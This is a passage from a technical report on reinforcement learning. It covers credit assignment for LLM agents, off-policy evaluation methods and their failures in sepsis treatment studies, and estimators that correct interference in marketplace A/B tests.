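Discounting led the models to take fewer turns. On the tasks that were hardest for a model trained with GRPO, it shortened the medium-sized model's average attempt from 31.2 turns to 24.1, and the model's success rate fell from 19.4 to 9.8 per cent. Even on easy tasks, the success rate fell from 95.2 to 88.6 per cent.

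These results are consistent with those from the guessing game. Binary search always finds the number within six guesses, so a model can learn to use fewer turns and still succeed. In AppWorld, an agent may have to read the list of alarms before it can change the right one. Reading the list doesn't pass any of the task's checks, but the agent can't do the task without it, and a discount penalises this turn as much as a useless one. Another difference is that Liu and colleagues were interested in how many turns the model took, while an AppWorld task counts as complete whether it takes 10 turns or the maximum of 50.

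### Credit for each turn or for the whole attempt

Even without discounting, a single reward for the whole attempt leaves out a lot of information. If every attempt at a task fails, GRPO gives them all an advantage of 0 and the model learns nothing from them. If some succeed, a failed attempt that did most of the task gets the same negative advantage as one that did none.

Ma and colleagues run the checks after every turn. They define progress as the share of checks passed, and reward each turn with half the change in progress. Suppose a task requires the agent to change one alarm and turn off two others, with one check for each. An agent that reads the list, makes the three changes and declares the task complete has returns of 1.5, 1.5, 1.33, 1.17 and 1 from its five turns. Reading the list gets as much credit as the first change because both returns include all the rewards.

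These rewards are a form of potential-based shaping, with progress as the potential. The original rule would set the potential to 0 at the end, which would cancel all the progress rewards in the total. Ma and colleagues keep the final potential so that a failed attempt scores higher the further it got. They prove that if some policy can always complete the task, the policies with the highest expected score are those with the highest chance of success. If the task can't always be completed, an agent may give up some chance of full success for more partial progress.

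To find out where the benefit came from, Ma and colleagues assigned the credit in several ways, all with γ = 1:

| Rewards and unit of credit | 4 billion | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only, whole attempt (GRPO) | 66.3% | 72.8% | 75.0% |
| Success and progress, whole attempt | 65.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| Success and progress, spread over tokens | 63.2% | 74.6% | 78.5% |
| Success and progress, each turn | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |

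Adding progress to the total score made little difference, but assigning it to the turns where it occurred helped more, especially for the smallest model. The advantage shrank as models grew, and at the largest size three other methods that reward only success also reached about 78 per cent. Larger models fail less often, so rewarding partial progress helps them less. The method also needs checks that can run partway through a task.

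Combining credit for individual steps with credit for the whole attempt can work better than using either alone. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Step credit is calculated by comparing what happened after different attempts reached the same observation. The success rate was 85.9 per cent with whole-attempt credit alone, 84.6 per cent with step credit alone, and 93.1 per cent with an equal mixture.

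Step credit is more specific but noisier, because it relies on small groups of comparable steps. In generalised advantage estimation, λ controls the same trade-off between bias and variance. Giving step credit more weight where the model's own response was unusually improbable raised success to 96.9 per cent, whereas assigning the same weights to steps at random reduced it to 88.5 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run, at the point with the best validation score, so a difference of a few points may not recur in another run.

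## Judging a policy from data gathered under another policy

An agent that can run a policy many times can estimate the policy's value by averaging the returns. In medicine and many businesses, trying a new policy may be dangerous or expensive, and at first the only data is a log of what happened under an older policy. Estimating a new policy's value from such a log is called off-policy evaluation.

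A new policy is hard to judge from an old policy's log because the new policy would produce different states. Suppose the owner of the rental home has long tossed a coin to decide whether to show the special offer, and now wants to know how many bookings to expect from always showing it. In the log, the home was free 62.5 per cent of the time, and a free home got a booking in 35 per cent of the steps with an offer. Multiplying the two gives 0.219 bookings per step. But if the owner always showed the offer, the home would be free only 58.8 per cent of the time, and the true figure is 0.206. The coin-toss policy gets 0.1875 bookings per step, so the calculation overstates the gain by 70 per cent. It counts only the offer's direct effect on bookings, not its indirect effect on how often the home is free.

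### Importance sampling over whole trajectories

Importance sampling corrects for the difference by giving more weight to the logged trajectories that the new policy would have produced more often. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The environment is the same under both policies, so its probabilities cancel when we divide one product by the other. The weight of a trajectory is therefore

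w = [π_new(a₀ | s₀) / π_old(a₀ | s₀)] × [π_new(a₁ | s₁) / π_old(a₁ | s₁)] × …

and the estimated value of the new policy is the average of w × G over all N logged trajectories, where G is the return. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, credit Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000) with the result that this estimate is unbiased. It needs no model of the environment. It does need overlap, which means that the old policy must sometimes have taken every action that the new policy might take in the same situation.

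The weights can give the estimate a high variance. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability and the new policy is deterministic. Each step at which the logged action matches the new policy's choice multiplies the weight by 2, and a single mismatch makes it 0. Over 20 steps, about one trajectory in a million matches throughout and gets a weight of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Even with a million logged trajectories, there is a 39 per cent chance that none of them matches and the estimate is 0.

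The problem is milder if the new policy is also random. A common measure of how much information remains is the effective sample size, roughly N divided by the average squared weight. For a log of a million trajectories it is:

| New policy's probability of the first action | Effective sample size, 20 steps | Effective sample size, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 456,000 | 19,800 |
| 0.9 | 50 | Below 1 |
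| 1.0 | About 1 | Below 1 |

The loss grows exponentially with the number of steps, even when the new policy differs only slightly from the old one. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* that the variance can be unbounded when the process never ends. The next section covers a similar weakness of unbiased estimators in A/B tests.

Per-decision importance sampling helps somewhat. It multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, because later actions can't have affected that reward. A reward at the fifth step then has a weight of at most 32 in the example. The method doesn't help if the only reward comes at the end.

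Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. If two of the million trajectories match the new policy and have returns of 3 and 5, the ordinary estimate is 8.4, which is higher than either return, and the weighted one is 4. The weighted estimate stays within the range of the observed returns, but it is biased. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is the return the old policy obtained. The bias disappears as the number of trajectories grows.

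### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation avoids the products of ratios by learning the new policy's action values from single steps. It begins with a guess for Q. For each logged step, in which action a in state s brought a reward r and led to state s′, it calculates a target

y = r + γ Σₐ′ π_new(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

It then fits a new Q to the targets, for example with a neural network, and repeats the process with the new Q. The average over a′ uses the new policy's probabilities, so the targets don't depend on which action the old policy took next.

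This is the repeated-guessing method for the Bellman equation, with logged steps in place of known probabilities. In the rental home example, with γ = 0.9 and enough data, the estimated value of showing the offer when the home is free approaches the true value of 2.225. In the 20-step example, half of the trajectories take the new policy's action at any given step, so a million trajectories provide about 500,000 examples of that action at each step.

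The method assumes that the state is complete and that the fitted Q can represent the true Q. Suppose an analyst fits one number for each action and ignores whether the home is free. The equation for the offer becomes Q = 0.219 + 0.9Q, which gives 2.19 in both states. The true value is close to 2.19 for a free home but is 1.82 for an occupied one, and more data will not correct the estimate.

Overlap matters here too, but its absence may go unnoticed. A network gives a value for every action in every state, even for combinations absent from the log, where the value may be little more than a guess. When Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy on hospital records, it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favored minimal treatment, which doctors had hardly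 ever tried on them.

### Ratios of occupancy measures

Liu and colleagues use importance sampling but apply it to states instead of trajectories. Let w(s) be the share of time the new policy spends in state s divided by the share the old policy spends there. The new policy's average reward is then the average over all logged steps of

w(s) × [π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)] × r

There is only one action ratio in each term, however long the log.

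The new policy's share of time in each state isn't in the log, but we can use the logged transitions to estimate w, the ratio of that share to the logging policy's. In the long run, the share of time the new policy spends in a state must equal the share of its transitions that lead into that state. Liu and colleagues choose the w that comes closest to satisfying this condition, as measured by the largest error over a set of test functions.

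The condition is easy to solve for the rental home. A free home with an offer gets a booking in 10.9 per cent of all steps in the log. The always-offer policy doubles the weight of these steps, so the flow from free to occupied is 0.219 w(free). Occupied homes become free in 18.75 per cent of all steps, so the flow back is 0.1875 w(occupied). The two flows must be equal, and the weighted shares 0.625 w(free) and 0.375 w(occupied) must add up to 1, which gives w(free) = 0.941 and w(occupied) = 1.098. The estimate is 0.625 × 0.941 × 0.35 = 0.206, which is correct. No step has a weight above 2.2, whereas a trajectory with 20 matching choices had a weight of over a million.

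This method relies on the Markov property, because it gives all visits to a state the same weight regardless of what came before. If the owner sometimes repaints the home and the log doesn't record it, the ratios are wrong. Importance sampling over trajectories would still work, provided the log contained the true probability of each action given the history. The occupancy method also needs a good estimate of w, which can be as hard to fit as Q when there are many states.

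### Doubly robust estimators

A doubly robust estimator starts with a fitted Q and uses weighted data to correct it. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, do this step by step, working backwards from the end of each trajectory:

Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ [Rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here ρₜ is the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities, and V̂ is the average of the fitted Q̂ under the new policy. The estimate is the average of D₀ over the log. It is unbiased if the ratios are right, even with a poor Q̂. A good Q̂ makes the term in brackets small, which reduces the variance. But the ratios still multiply from step to step, so a long trajectory can have a very large weight.

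Replacing the product of ratios with an occupancy ratio removes this problem:

value = V̂(s₀) + 1/(1−γ) × average of w(s) ρ(a, s) [r + γV̂(s′) − Q̂(s, a)]

The average is over logged steps, and w now compares the new policy's discounted share of time in each state with the state's share of the log. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines the two estimates, and its estimator is accurate if either of them is. Kallus and Uehara, in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, show that an estimator of this kind can reach the lowest variance theoretically possible in large samples.

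Take the analyst whose crude Q̂ gives 2.19 in both states, and suppose the home is occupied at the start, so that the true value of always showing the offer is 1.82. The term in brackets averages +0.131 when the home is free and −0.219 when it is occupied. Under the new policy the home is free for 52 per cent of the discounted time, so with the right occupancy ratio the correction is

10 × (0.520 × 0.131 − 0.480 × 0.219) = −0.367

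and the estimate becomes 1.82. If the analyst had a perfect Q̂ instead, the term in brackets would average zero in every state, and an error in w would do no harm. If both are wrong, nothing guarantees a good answer. With the crude Q̂ and w set to 1 everywhere, the correction is 0 and the estimate stays at 2.19.

| Estimator | What has to be right | What the log has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over trajectories | Action probabilities | Whole sequences of the new policy's actions |
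| Fitted Q evaluation | State description and Q | The new policy's actions in each state it reaches |
| Occupancy ratios | State description, action probabilities and w | The same |
| Doubly robust, with occupancy ratios | State description, and either Q or both the action probabilities and w | The same |

### Treatment-confounder feedback and the g-formula

Medical statisticians describe the same problem in different terms. A confounder influences both the treatment and the outcome, as the severity of an illness can. Statisticians usually adjust for it by comparing treated and untreated patients of equal severity. This adjustment fails when earlier treatment also changes severity, a situation called treatment-confounder feedback.

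Consider 1,000 patients who may receive a drug on two days. Half of them, chosen at random, get it on the first day. On the second day, 40 per cent of these patients are severely ill, compared with 80 per cent of the others. Doctors then give the drug to 90 per cent of the severely ill and 10 per cent of the rest. The risk of death depends on the second day's severity and treatment:

| Condition on day 2 | Risk with drug on day 2 | Risk without |
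|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40% | 60% |
| Mild | 10% | 20% |

The drug helps everyone. Yet 35.7 per cent of patients treated on both days die, compared with 32.3 per cent of those never treated, because doctors treat mostly severely ill patients on the second day. Comparing patients of equal severity shows a benefit of 10 or 20 percentage points, but this leaves out the first dose's benefit to patients it kept from becoming severely ill.

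The g-formula, which James Robins introduced in 1986, handles both problems. For treatments a₀ and a₁ and second-day severity l, it is

P(death under a₀, a₁) = Σₗ P(l | a₀) × P(death | a₀, l, a₁)

Treating on both days gives 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22%, and never treating gives 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%, so the true benefit is 30 percentage points. In this report's terms, P(l | a₀) is a transition probability, and the formula is the undiscounted Bellman equation with the patient's whole history as the state.

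Importance sampling, which statisticians call inverse probability weighting, gives the same answer. Of the patients treated on both days, 72 of the severely ill and 3 of the mildly ill die. The probability of receiving both doses was 0.5 × 0.9 for the severely ill and 0.5 × 0.1 for the mildly ill, so the weights, which are the inverses of these probabilities, are 2.22 and 20. The weighted number of deaths is 160 + 60 = 220 out of 1,000. The 30 mildly ill patients who got both doses stand for 600 people, so two or three chance deaths among them would change the result considerably.

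Suppose doctors had given the drug to every severely ill patient on the second day. The only patients never treated would be mildly ill, and weighted importance sampling would put the death rate without treatment at 20 per cent instead of 52. Here the problem can be detected from the weights, which should average about 1 over all 1,000 patients but average 0.2.

The g-formula also requires that the records include every confounder. Gottesman and colleagues, citing Robins, note that no statistical test can confirm this. Checking it requires medical knowledge of how doctors make decisions.

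### The AI Clinician

Sepsis, a severe infection that leads to organ failure, became the best-known test case for these methods. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and have to adjust the doses repeatedly. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a policy on records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital.

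The researchers divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps and sorted the measurements into 750 states. Five dose levels for each of the two treatments gave 25 actions. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death, and γ was 0.99. They built 500 such models and chose among them with weighted importance sampling. On 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals, the chosen policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' policy.

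A deterministic policy would match very few complete records, so for the evaluation Komorowski and colleagues assumed that the policy took the recommended action 99 per cent of the time and shared the remaining 1 per cent among the other 24 actions. This keeps every patient in the calculation, but the estimate still depends mostly on patients whose treatment matched the recommendations. If doctors took two actions equally often, a step with the recommended action gets over 2,000 times the weight of a step with the other action.

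### Why never treating patients looked good

Gottesman and colleagues, three of whom also helped develop the AI Clinician, had already examined such estimates on records of 19,275 sepsis patients from the same hospital. They trained a policy on 80 per cent of the patients, tested it on the other 3,855, and repeated this with 50 random splits. On average, only 25 test patients had a weight above zero. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, whereas a typical stay lasted 13. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

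The unweighted estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. Estimates from a fitted model varied much less but were far too optimistic. Some were around 70, although with the discount factor of 0.95, a value of 50 already corresponds to no deaths. One weighted estimator ranked a policy of never treating anyone highest. Only patients who had received neither treatment counted towards that estimate, and these were the healthier ones, as in the two-day example.

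In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noted that the AI Clinician's own evaluation also gave a policy of no drugs a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy in most of the 500 models. They argued that patients who died despite intensive treatment count fully against the doctors but drop out of the AI's estimate whenever the AI would have treated them differently.

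They also objected to the four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, then recover after a vasopressor, within one step, so the record may show normal pressure together with the drug. In their own version, with one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, the learned policy left a patient with dangerously low blood pressure untreated for hours.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues agreed that the estimate for giving no drugs reflects only the healthiest patients. They denied that this explains the AI's score, since the AI gives more vasopressors than doctors do. They also rejected the reconstruction because it used a different model and a small, unusual group of patients. They said they had never claimed the system was ready for bedside use.

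Two of their other arguments are weaker than they look. The first is that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of patients had received the recommended action. That shows overlap for single steps, but even if doctors choose the recommended action half of the time, their choices will match it at all 13 steps in only one record in 8,192. The second is that their model predicted a death rate of 22.47 per cent, almost exactly the actual 22.5. But that simulation followed the doctors' policy, for which the data are plentiful, so it doesn't test the model's predictions for a different policy.

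Another argument for the AI Clinician was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to its recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will seem right.

The estimates also depend on how the analyst describes the state and the doctors' behaviour. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups several times, changing only the random starting point of the sorting algorithm, and the resulting policies agreed with the first one on 26 per cent of treatment choices. The analyst also has to estimate how likely the doctors were to choose each action, and *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) stresses the importance of estimating these probabilities accurately. If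 each probability is 10 per cent too low, a 13-step record gets almost four times the weight it should. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) left out off-policy evaluation for reasons like these.

### When to start vasopressin

Patients in septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors may later add a second, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to decide when to add vasopressin. The only choice each hour is whether to start the drug, which leaves far fewer possible sequences than choosing among 25 actions would.

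They trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, with γ = 0.99. The reward combined survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, organ failure, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation. They then tested the rule on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 others. In the outside data, it differed from the doctors mainly in how often and at what norepinephrine dose it started vasopressin:

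| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours after onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Weighted importance sampling estimated the rule's reward at 31 points above the doctors', with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 15 to 52. For the 628 California patients alone, the interval was −48 to 129. The points measure the combined reward, so they don't translate directly into lives saved.

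To study mortality, Kalimouttou and colleagues compared hours when the doctors' decision agreed with the rule with hours when it didn't, using inverse probability weights to adjust for the patient's changing condition. Agreement was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91).

The study has much more data than the earlier work, but the overlap between the rule's choices and the doctors' is still limited. The rule would have given vasopressin to at least 81 per cent of the outside patients who never received it. Doctors gave the drug to 2,362 patients for whom the rule also recommended it, but only 338 of them, or 14 per cent, got it in the hour the rule recommended.

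The result was also sensitive to choices in the analysis. With γ = 0.95, the odds ratio was 0.91 and its interval included 1. The result was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps, or with equal weights on the parts of the reward. An unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it raised both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by about 46 per cent. That threshold isn't high for intensive care, and the data didn't record the source of the infection or how quickly doctors brought it under control.

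Earlier randomised trials suggest a smaller benefit. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, cites a relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) for drugs of this type and advises caution because the new result is better than expected. However, the trials mostly tested whether to give vasopressin rather than when, and timing could matter. *The Eight Unanswered and Answered Questions about the Use of Vasopressors* describes one trial in which, among patients in less severe shock, 26.5 per cent died with vasopressin and 35.7 per cent died without it, which is consistent with a benefit from starting earlier.

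### From records to trials

Estimates from records are most useful for choosing what to test next. They can compare treatments that doctors already use on similar patients, and show when there is too little data to judge a proposal. Gottesman and colleagues recommend staying close to current practice and reporting the effective sample size. They also suggest policies that allow several treatments in each state, because more of the records can then be used in the estimate. But no estimator can recover the effect of a treatment that doctors never gave to some kinds of patient, or adjust for a reason for treatment that nobody wrote down. Estimating effects that occur after the records end, such as disability years later, requires the further assumptions discussed in the section on effects that appear after an experiment.

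No trial seems to have randomised patients to either learned policy. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is the protocol for an observational study in four intensive-care units that aims to check that the software works reliably in real time. The registry entry for *AI Clinician XP2* lists a target of 64 participants and has not changed since February 2023.

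A randomised trial of vasopressin timing is further along. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternates monthly between recommending vasopressin once the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 µg/kg/min and waiting until it reaches 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. With the planned 2,050 patients, the trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0 to 27.6 per cent.

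Enrolment was due to end in July 2025. The registry entry, *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, still listed the trial as active in May 2026, and there appear to be no published results yet. The learned rule's median starting dose of 0.20 lies between the two thresholds. A lower death rate with the earlier threshold would support starting vasopressin sooner, but would not show whether the rule picks the right hour for each patient.

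## Experiments in which a treatment changes a shared state

An online company can test a new policy with an experiment instead of judging it from old records. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns each customer to a treatment group, which gets the new version, or a control group, which gets the old one, and then compares the groups' average outcomes. Randomisation makes the groups alike at the start. The comparison also assumes that one customer's treatment doesn't affect another customer's outcome, which randomisation doesn't ensure. This assumption fails when both groups draw on the same stock of goods, drivers or viewers' attention, a problem statisticians call interference.

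In 2014, Blake and Coey found a large case of interference in an experiment on marketing emails at the auction site eBay. They concluded that estimates which ignored the interference exaggerated the emails' effect by about a factor of 2, according to Holtz and Aral's *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020).

For example, suppose 200 items are up for auction and all of them will sell. Without emails, each half of the users wins 100. If emails make one half bid more, that half might win 110 and leave 90 for the other. The experiment would then show a gain of 22 per cent, but emailing everyone would still sell only 200 items. The control group no longer shows what would happen without emails, because its members have lost auctions to people who received emails.

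Blake and Coey corrected for this by comparing auctions instead of buyers, using only auctions in which most bidders came from the same group. This removes interference within an auction but not between auctions, since an email may lead someone to bid on one camera instead of another. Many marketplaces also lack a unit as convenient as an auction.

Interference can also hide a real improvement. In *The Design of A/B Tests in an Online Marketplace*, Wang describes a test of a search ranking that uses the predicted quality of auction items. The old ranking puts the auctions that end soonest first. If the new ranking makes its users more interested in good items, the control group may still win many of those items, because the old ranking displays auctions prominently just before they end. The test would then understate the benefit of the new ranking.

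### The special offer as an A/B test

Suppose the owner of the rental home tests the special offer by tossing a coin at every step, and wants to know how many more bookings per step the home would get if every customer saw it. If a free home gets a booking with probability x, the home is free for a share 0.5/(0.5 + x) of the time in the long run, because it must become free as often as it becomes occupied. This gives:

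| | Share of time free | Chance of a booking when free | Bookings per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show the offer | 0.588 | 0.35 | 0.2059 |
| Never show the offer | 0.667 | 0.25 | 0.1667 |
| Test, steps with the offer | 0.625 | 0.35 | 0.2188 |
| Test, steps without the offer | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.1563 |

The true gain is 0.2059 − 0.1667 = 0.0392 bookings per step. The difference in means from the test is 0.2188 − 0.1563 = 0.0625, which is 59 per cent too high.

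Neither average in the test matches what the owner would get by always or never showing the offer. The average for steps with the offer is too high, because the steps without it leave the home free more often than it would be if the owner always showed the offer. The average for steps without the offer is too low, because earlier offers have filled the home. The coin toss makes the home equally likely to be free in both groups of steps, but neither policy would produce that share of free steps. A longer test would estimate 0.0625 more precisely but would not correct these errors.

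### Comparing action values instead of rewards

Farias and colleagues keep the coin-toss test and change what the analyst compares. Their estimator, Differences-In-Q's (DQ), uses action values in place of immediate rewards:

DQ = average of Q(s, treatment) − Q(s, control) over the states visited in the test

Here Q assumes that the coin tossing continues after the current step. For an occupied home the difference is zero, because nobody can book it. For a free home, the offer adds 0.10 to the chance of a booking now, and it makes the home 0.10 more likely to be occupied at the next step. Under the coin-toss policy, an occupied home is worth 0.375 bookings less than a free one when we measure rewards against the long-run average. The home is free 0.625 of the time, so

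DQ = 0.625 × (0.10 − 0.10 × 0.375) = 0.0391.

The estimate of 0.0391 is 0.4 per cent too low. It is close because it equals the rate at which bookings rise with the probability of showing the offer when that probability is one half. This rate falls from 0.0444 when the owner never shows the offer to 0.0346 when the owner always does. The true gain is the average rate over the whole range, which the rate in the middle approximates well. If the owner showed the offer at only a tenth of the steps, the same calculation would give 0.0433, which is 10 per cent too high.

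The approximation improves as the effect of the offer gets smaller:

| Chance of a booking with the offer | True gain | Difference in means | DQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.0208 | 0.0323 (55% too high) | 0.0208 (0.1% too low) |
| 0.35 | 0.0392 | 0.0625 (59% too high) | 0.0391 (0.4% too low) |
| 0.45 | 0.0702 | 0.1176 (68% too high) | 0.0692 (1.4% too low) |

The relative error of the difference in means hardly changes as the offer gets weaker, and it never falls below 50 per cent. This matters because most changes that companies test have small effects.

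Farias and colleagues also give a formula for DQ's bias in this example, which yields 6.7 per cent with these numbers. The formula overstates the bias because of a slip in their appendix. They calculate the action values using the share of time that the home is free when the owner never shows the offer (0.667), but the definition uses the share under the coin-toss policy (0.625). Their general proof doesn't rely on this calculation.

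### The price of an unbiased estimate

The off-policy estimators of the previous section can remove the bias completely. The cost is variance, which Farias and colleagues compare for a market with N identical homes. If δ is the most that the treatment can change the probabilities of the next state, the estimators compare as follows:

| Estimator | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Proportional to δ, like the effect itself | Does not grow with N |
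| Unbiased off-policy estimators | None | Can grow exponentially with N |
| DQ | At most proportional to δ² | Grows no faster than N |

Unbiased estimators have extra variance because they have to learn a weight ζ(s) for each state from data, including states that rarely occur in the test. The true gain is exactly the average used in DQ with these weights applied, whereas DQ sets every weight to 1. A state's weight is the average of the shares of time that the always-treat and never-treat policies spend in it, divided by its share in the test. For a free rental home, the weight is 0.6275/0.625 = 1.004, and multiplying 0.0391 by 1.004 gives the true gain of 0.0392.

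In a large market, these weights can become extreme. Suppose a market has N homes and is rarely full, with 60 per cent of homes occupied during the test and 70 per cent if everyone were shown the offer. The number of occupied homes then roughly follows a Poisson distribution, and the average squared ratio between the two policies' shares of time at each occupancy level is about e^(N/60). This is 2.7 with 60 homes and 22,000 with 600, so in the larger market the effective sample size is a tiny fraction of the data.

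The comparison assumes that the analyst learns about each state separately. An analyst who assumes that customers respond to the offer the same way regardless of how many homes are left can pool the data and get a much more precise estimate, but that estimate will be biased too if the assumption is wrong. The guarantee for DQ also requires the influence of the system's past states to fade reasonably fast. The slower it fades, the larger the proven bound on the bias.

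### Simulated rentals and ride-hailing

Another option is to improve the experiment instead of the estimator. In two-sided randomisation, the company assigns both customers and homes at random, and the offer appears only when a treated customer looks at a treated home. This reveals some of the competition between homes. For example, if treated customers book fewer untreated homes than control customers do, the offer is diverting some bookings from untreated homes to treated ones.

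Farias and colleagues tried all these methods in a simulated market with 5,000 homes and a true effect of 1.5 per cent. The difference in means had the least variance but one of the largest biases. Two-sided randomisation had much less bias and modestly more variance. Off-policy estimators had the most variance. DQ had the least bias, and its variance was similar to that of two-sided randomisation. When customers arrive much faster than homes become free, two-sided randomisation is nearly unbiased and can do better than DQ.

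They also simulated ride-hailing in Manhattan, with about 300,000 requests and 7,000 drivers a day. For each request, the dispatcher could choose an idle driver or one who already had passengers. Under the old rule, the dispatcher chose an idle driver only if this cost no more than using one with passengers. Under the new rules, the idle driver could cost up to 30, 50 or 70 per cent more. Sending an idle driver to one customer leaves fewer for the next, so one would expect strong interference.

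The true effects of the three rules were +0.5, −0.9 and −4.6 per cent. In 50 simulated runs of 300,000 requests each, only DQ estimated the right sign for all three. None of the other methods gave a positive estimate for the first rule, so a company relying on any of them would have rejected an improvement. Neither two-sided randomisation nor the off-policy estimators did better than the difference in means.

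DQ's relative error was larger here than in the rental market. There are too many possible arrangements of drivers to learn a value for each, so the analysts estimated values with a linear formula based on how many drivers had no passengers, one passenger, and so on. The formula leaves out the drivers' locations, and the theory doesn't cover the error this causes. The test was also a simulation, so the estimates could be checked against the true effect, which the company couldn't do in a real city.

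### Viewers' attention at Douyin

*Correcting for Interference in Experiments* (Farias, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a planned feature on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, that lets creators stream in high definition. Douyin wants to know whether viewers will spend more time in the app, but it has to randomise creators because it can't control which viewers see the feature. The creators share viewers' time, so a viewer who watches one creator for longer may have less time for the next.

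In their example, a viewer has 30 minutes and would watch an ordinary video for 15 minutes or a high-definition one for 20. The second video gets the remaining 15 minutes if the first is ordinary, but only 10 if the first is in high definition. High-definition videos therefore get an average of 16.25 minutes, 2.5 minutes more than the 13.75 for ordinary ones. But the viewer always leaves after 30 minutes, so high definition doesn't increase total viewing time.

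DQ counts the time a viewer spends on a video and on everything after it. For the first video, this is 30 minutes regardless of format. For the second, it is the time left, which doesn't depend on that video's format either, so the estimated effect is zero. If viewers watched three videos a day regardless of format, with no limit on their time, both methods would give the correct gain of 15 minutes.

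To use this version of DQ, the analyst doesn't need to know the viewer's state, which might include mood, battery life and everything watched so far. Because a viewing session ends, the analyst can add up the observed time from each video to the end of the session, as in a Monte Carlo return. Equivalently, the analyst can count the treated videos up to and including each video, subtract the number of untreated ones, and multiply the time spent on that video by the difference. This is a simple form of credit assignment, in which each minute counts towards the current video and every earlier one, since any of them might have affected it.

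The Douyin team built the DQ estimator into the company's experimentation platform and tested it in a large simulator of that system. The bias of the difference in means was at least nine times the true effect. DQ's mean squared error was 99 per cent lower than that of the best existing alternative. These figures come from the simulator, not from live experiments on viewers. The proven upper bound on DQ's bias grows with the cube of the expected session length, so the guarantee is much weaker for long sessions.

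### The truncated policy gradient

A rental business or taxi service runs continuously, so adding up all the rewards after an offer would include months of bookings unrelated to that offer. Conditions also change over the day and the year, so a single set of action values may not describe the whole experiment. In *Estimation of Treatment Effects Under Nonstationarity via the Truncated Policy Gradient Estimator*, Johari, Peng and Xing (2026) add up only k rewards, starting with the current one, and compare these sums between treated and untreated steps.

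The estimator gets its name because, without the cut-off, it would estimate the policy gradient, which for the rental home is the 0.0391 found above. One offer adds 0.0625 bookings at the same step on average, then −0.01875 at the next step, −0.00375 at the one after, and so on, each a fifth of the one before. Cutting off the sum at different points gives:

| Rewards in each sum (k) | Average estimate | Typical chance error after 10,000 steps |
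|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.0438 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.0400 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.0391 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.0391 | 0.051 |

The chance errors assume that the offer's effect is small. With k = 1, the method is the difference in means. Using three rewards removes nearly all the bias, and increasing k to 100 only adds noise. A small k has the same drawback as a low discount factor in training, because it leaves out later effects.

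The right k depends on how long the effects last. If guests stayed for 20 steps on average instead of two, the true gain would be only 0.0021, because the home would usually be occupied anyway. With k = 3, the average estimate would be 0.0072, more than three times the true gain.

Johari and colleagues suggest a way to choose k after the experiment and show how to calculate confidence intervals. These intervals are for the estimator's average at a fixed k. They don't account for the bias from cutting off later effects or from using a gradient to approximate a large change. With long stays and k = 3, a very narrow interval could therefore centre on 0.0072 and exclude the true gain.

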